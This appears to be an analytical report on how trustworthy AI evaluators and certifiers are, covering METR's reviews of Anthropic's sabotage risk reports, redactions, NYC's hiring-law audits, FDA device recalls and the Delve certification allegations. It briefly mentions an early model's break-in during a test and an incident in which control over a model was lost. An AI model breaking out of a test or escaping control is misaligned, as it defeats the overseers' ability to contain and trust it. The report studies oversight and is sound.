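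Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to come close to financial independence. Operational independence is nearly impossible, because nobody can test a lab's unreleased models without the lab's help.

### What evaluators see and what they may publish

METR's access to Anthropic has varied widely. The first two of the five assessments in the table are METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The third is METR's (2026) pre-release test of the model Mythos 5, and the last two are the reviews of the August risk report.

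| Date | What METR assessed | What METR had | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report and other material | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Early 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other material | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5's ability to do AI research | The model and a little extra information | Probably could not fully automate projects lasting several weeks |
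| October 2026 | Misalignment risk | Only Anthropic's internal report | Risk low, but evidence inadequate |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research | The private report and extensive other data | Risk low, but warning threshold plausibly crossed |

METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all four of its reviews of the company's risk reports. That could mean that the risk was low each time, or that METR is lenient. The last two verdicts make leniency less likely, because METR publicly criticised the lab it most depended on for access shortly before that lab sold shares to the public.

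Evaluators' access can be very brief. METR (2026) could use a later version, Mythos 5.1, for ten business days. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, one interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. It would probably have repeated any mistake Anthropic made in those scores. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

The rules on publication have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether the findings depended on the removed information.

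METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Readers got a conclusion from an evaluator that had seen far more than in October, but they could check less of the reasoning. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because describing how a lab speeds up research could well help its rivals, but the removal also keeps the public from judging the most important evidence.

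The terms of outside evaluations can be better when several labs take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the removals it discloses, none of these labs removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

Evaluators also depend on what a lab's employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

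The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A lab has to protect its secrets, and a safety researcher can break confidentiality rules like anyone else. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, other employees may now tell evaluators less because they aren't sure what they're allowed to say. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing what its staff may share with evaluators and by letting someone independent review the three cases.

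### Whether anyone can check the evaluators

METR's verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 shows how hard it is to check an evaluator's past judgements. METR based it partly on the fact that the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. One of Anthropic's four break-ins had involved an early version of the model in January, but nobody knew this until August. The break-in happened during a test and was far from catastrophic, so METR's conclusion may still have been right. But the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than METR could have realised at the time.

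Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the labs. Her example is METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which she thinks a careful reader can interpret about as well as she can. The report explains METR's methods, but METR did not publish its prompts or code. Publishing evidence lets experts check an evaluator's reasoning, but it doesn't show how often the evaluator is right. A lab can also easily prevent experts from checking the reasoning, as the removals from the November assessment show.

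Evaluators could build a track record faster by making more predictions that others can test. METR's statement that Mythos 5 probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks is specific enough for Anthropic, at least, to check, whereas "the risk of catastrophe is low" is almost impossible to score. Suppose an evaluator published 30 specific predictions over three years. If the predictions were independent and each had a 90% chance of being right, the evaluator would have a 97% chance of getting at least 24 right. If each had only a 60% chance, it would have less than a 2% chance of doing so. Someone other than the evaluator and the lab would have to choose the questions, since either could otherwise pick easy ones.

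## The track record of AI regulators and certifiers

New York State auditors re-checked companies that New York City had already reviewed under its law on hiring algorithms. Their audit is the closest thing we have to a measured miss rate for an AI regulator. We know more about the powers and procedures of other AI regulators and certifiers than about how often they are wrong.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

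New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.8 (0.4 divided by 0.5). Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply whatever ratio it reports.

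Few employers posted bias audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) had posted a notice.

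The 95% figure may include employers that didn't break the law, because the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and two companies with identical software can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't distinguish a company that breaks the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

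The posted audits look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people who work for audit firms said that many hiring tools fall below that level and that some clients had paid for an audit but not posted it. Employers have a reason to hide bad results, since a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines.

Even a good ratio may be wrong if many applicants don't state their sex or race. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 bias audits published by November 2024 and found that missing data could often conceal ratios below 0.8. Suppose a tool selected 50 of the 100 men and 45 of the 100 women who stated their sex, for a ratio of 0.9. If it also selected 25 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women who did not state theirs, the true ratio would be 0.73.

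### Re-checking the city's reviews

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had examined the posted bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations.

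If all 17 were real, the city missed 94% of violations, whether or not the 17 included the one it found. If only four were real, including the one the city found, it missed 75%. These rates count violations rather than companies, and one company may have had several. Unlike the state inspectors who re-checked hospitals for Medicare, the Comptroller's staff knew what the city had concluded, so they may have looked harder for mistakes. The city has declined to investigate all the potential violations fully, so we may never learn the true rate.

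Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with posted audits. The re-check therefore measured how well the city spots faults in published audits, but not how well it finds companies that illegally publish none, which may be the larger problem.

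The department relied mainly on complaints to find those companies, and it received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system with 12 calls to the city's 311 hotline, and nine never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a complaint system like this would have produced little evidence either way. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It defended its reliance on complaints, citing limited resources, and declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up another way to find violators.

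### Recalls of AI medical devices

The FDA has judged far more AI products than most regulators. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that most of these products go through a route called 510(k), in which the maker must show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. The maker doesn't have to run a new trial showing that the device helps patients. Two studies have examined how often makers later recalled such devices.

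| | Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of 182 recalls came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days after authorisation |
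| Link to missing evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without clinical validation | Recall rate of 7.8% without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

Lee and colleagues note that the share of recalls in the first year was about double that for all 510(k) devices, which suggests that the FDA's checks miss faults that soon appear in ordinary use. They propose requiring trials before clearance, or making clearances expire unless the maker produces confirming data.

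It is less certain that clinical studies would prevent recalls. Ren and colleagues found that devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled, but the gap shrank after they accounted for other differences between devices. For one common type of device, they estimated the risk of recall in the first year at 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges. The type of device seems to matter more. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software.

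That low figure may mean the software is safer, or that its faults are harder to notice. Someone will report a broken scanner, but perhaps not a program that overlooks slightly more tumours than a radiologist would. Recalls, like the safety problems found in drugs after approval, therefore don't measure the share of faulty products that regulators fail to catch.

### Powers on paper

The bodies that oversee the most capable AI models have had much less time to act than the FDA. The table separates what the law allows them to do from examples of what they have done.

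| Body or law | Powers on paper | Examples of action |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test general-purpose models, order their withdrawal, and fine makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Organised the drafting of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | None to demand access or block a release | Tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release in 2024, with the labs' agreement |
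| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None to demand access or block a release | Published a comparison of models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek with American ones in September 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law | Large labs must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026, with the first public summary of incident reports due from 2027 |

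The Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. Even a very active AI Office would have had little time to use this power, so a lack of fines so far would be almost no evidence of how competent it is.

The British and American institutes have started to build a track record by publishing results that other researchers can compare with their own. But like METR, they depend on the labs for access to models. The American institute is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Its comparison of American models with DeepSeek's may be accurate, but a harsh report on an American lab would be better evidence of impartiality.

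California's law leaves out many incidents the public would want to know about. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, so the breach of Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified on that ground.

Some state laws also take effect before officials have settled how to apply them. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to notify employees when they use AI in certain employment decisions. The state was supposed to specify how employers should give this notice, but as of June it had postponed those rules.

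### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied an auditor that it has a system for managing AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and ways of monitoring risks. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001* notes that the standard does not regulate what an AI system produces or require particular technical methods. One reason for this approach is that many AI failures result from unclear responsibility or poor monitoring, not just from the algorithm.

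The audit has two stages. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, the auditor first spends a day or two checking whether the company's policies and documents are ready. In the second stage, which usually takes one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, watches how they work and collects evidence that they follow the policies. The certificate runs on a three-year cycle with follow-up reviews.

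A certified company can still sell a dangerous chatbot, but publicity can obscure this. Gauthier and Leist correctly state in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001 certification* that the certificate covers the management system for IBM's Granite models. But someone who reads only the headline could easily think an auditor had tested the models.

### The allegations against Delve

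A certificate is worth even less if nobody did the checks behind it. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, an American start-up that helps companies get compliance certificates, of faking much of the process. The accusations concern ISO/IEC 27001, an information-security standard, and SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm attests to how well a company protects its customers' data. Delve also advertises help with ISO/IEC 42001 "in days, not months" (Delve's *ISO 42001*), but the leaked files included no certificates for that standard.

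deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company supplied made-up records of board meetings and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. The evidence includes 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts, of which 493 contained the same passage about security software. All 259 reports that covered a period of operation stated that the client had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers.

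Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies this. It states that independent, licensed auditors test the evidence and issue the final reports, that similar wording is normal because clients adopt standard controls, and that the pre-filled documents are templates for customers to edit. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik apologised for falling short of the company's standards. Kaushik said Delve had removed some audit firms and was offering free re-audits, and blamed the leak on a cyberattack by someone who had bought the service under false pretences.

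Standard wording can explain identical descriptions of security software much better than it can explain identical findings. If each client had a 99% chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be only 7%. At 95%, it would be about two in a million. An auditor could have corrected the drafts later, but deepdelver compared several with the final versions and found no changes in the text. How the documents leaked doesn't affect whether they are genuine, and Kaushik describes the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own.

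Still, the accuser is anonymous, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the claims as unproven. The free re-audits could help settle the matter if an auditor whom Delve had not chosen did them and published how many companies failed. LiteLLM, a Delve customer that makes software for connecting to AI models, had advertised both certificates before a malware incident, TechInformed reports. Its chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that it would seek both again through another compliance company, with independent auditors. The malware incident is weak evidence against the original certificates, because well-run companies also suffer attacks.

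### Certifying outcomes instead of procedures

*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, published by the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, proposes certificates based on what AI systems do for people once they are in use. It argues that buyers can't tell careful companies from careless ones that make the same claims, so careful companies aren't rewarded for spending more. The paper compares ten existing standards, laws and tools and finds that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. It rates ISO/IEC 42001 as strong on assurance but gives it the lowest rating for evidence of impact.

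Under the proposal, independent certifiers would assess deployed systems over time, and a company would need stronger evidence of benefit to reach a higher tier. The paper argues that this is not too demanding because labs already produce much of the evidence, such as test results and incident records. It also argues that certificates can complement laws, which are slow, but acknowledges that certificates will change little unless buyers, insurers and investors use them.

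Outcomes are much closer than procedures to what the parent wants to know, but they take time to appear, and a lab may replace the model before anyone has measured them. It is also hard to tell whether the model caused them. If children who use a homework chatbot get better grades, the chatbot may have helped, or keener pupils may have chosen to use it. A certifier would need a comparison group, ideally a randomly assigned one, and the labs' files don't contain that evidence.

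Combining benefit and harm in one certificate could also let benefits offset serious harm. The paper praises a rating system for green buildings that awards partial credit, so a building can be weak in one area and still earn a certificate. This is reasonable for water use and building materials, but a chatbot that encourages a few children to harm themselves should not be able to make up for it by improving most children's grades. The proposal includes a minimum standard for risk, which would have to apply however large the benefits were.

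The paper also offers SOC 2 as a model, because it became almost compulsory once large customers demanded it from suppliers. This shows how a certificate can spread, but not that it is accurate. The same pressure also creates demand for the quick certificates that Delve offered. The proposal calls for certifiers without conflicts of interest and for reviews of whether they reach consistent verdicts, but certifiers who are all equally lenient would also be consistent. The Gujarat experiment suggests stronger safeguards, in which someone other than the company being certified assigns and pays the certifier and repeats part of its work.

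Connecticut could test some of this, because a law signed in June 2026 creates a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems. If the state submitted ten systems with known faults and ten sound ones to each organisation, it would soon learn whether any organisation missed many of the faults or rejected nearly everything.

### Trusting a body too new to have a record

People can judge whether a new overseer has the means and motives to do its job well, even before it has produced results.

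Independence means the overseer doesn't lose money, access or its leaders' jobs for reaching an unwelcome verdict. Access means it can choose what to test and see the evidence it asks for, instead of relying on what the company offers. Without access, even an honest overseer can miss a fault the company knows about.

Penalties matter only if companies expect to face them. An employer that breaks New York City's hiring law could in theory owe $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. But if the city catches one violator in 1,000, the expected fine is about $550, which may well be less than the price of a bias audit. The overseer's own staff should also face consequences if they hide a result or skip a check.

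New York's enforcement agency didn't depend on fees from employers and could fine them, yet it apparently missed most of the problems in the audits it reviewed. Such independence and the power to fine therefore don't guarantee skill. A new overseer can show skill before it has a track record by taking a test that someone else designed and seeded with known problems, then publishing its score.

If an AI regulator or certifier has to publish its own errors, people can replace provisional trust with trust based on results. To find those errors, someone independent has to re-inspect a random sample of its decisions. If a thorough re-inspection of 60 randomly chosen approvals found no bad ones, the rule of three would put the share of bad approvals below about 5%, with 95% confidence. The regulator or certifier should publish its wrongful rejections too.

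The duty should apply to every overseer of the same kind. Suppose two regulators each wrongly approve ten systems, and one publishes all ten errors while the other admits to two. The public would probably trust the less honest one more. The law should also require overseers to keep old decisions available. Gerchick and colleagues found that some New York employers and auditors had posted each new bias audit at the same web address as the last, so the earlier results were lost unless someone had saved a copy.
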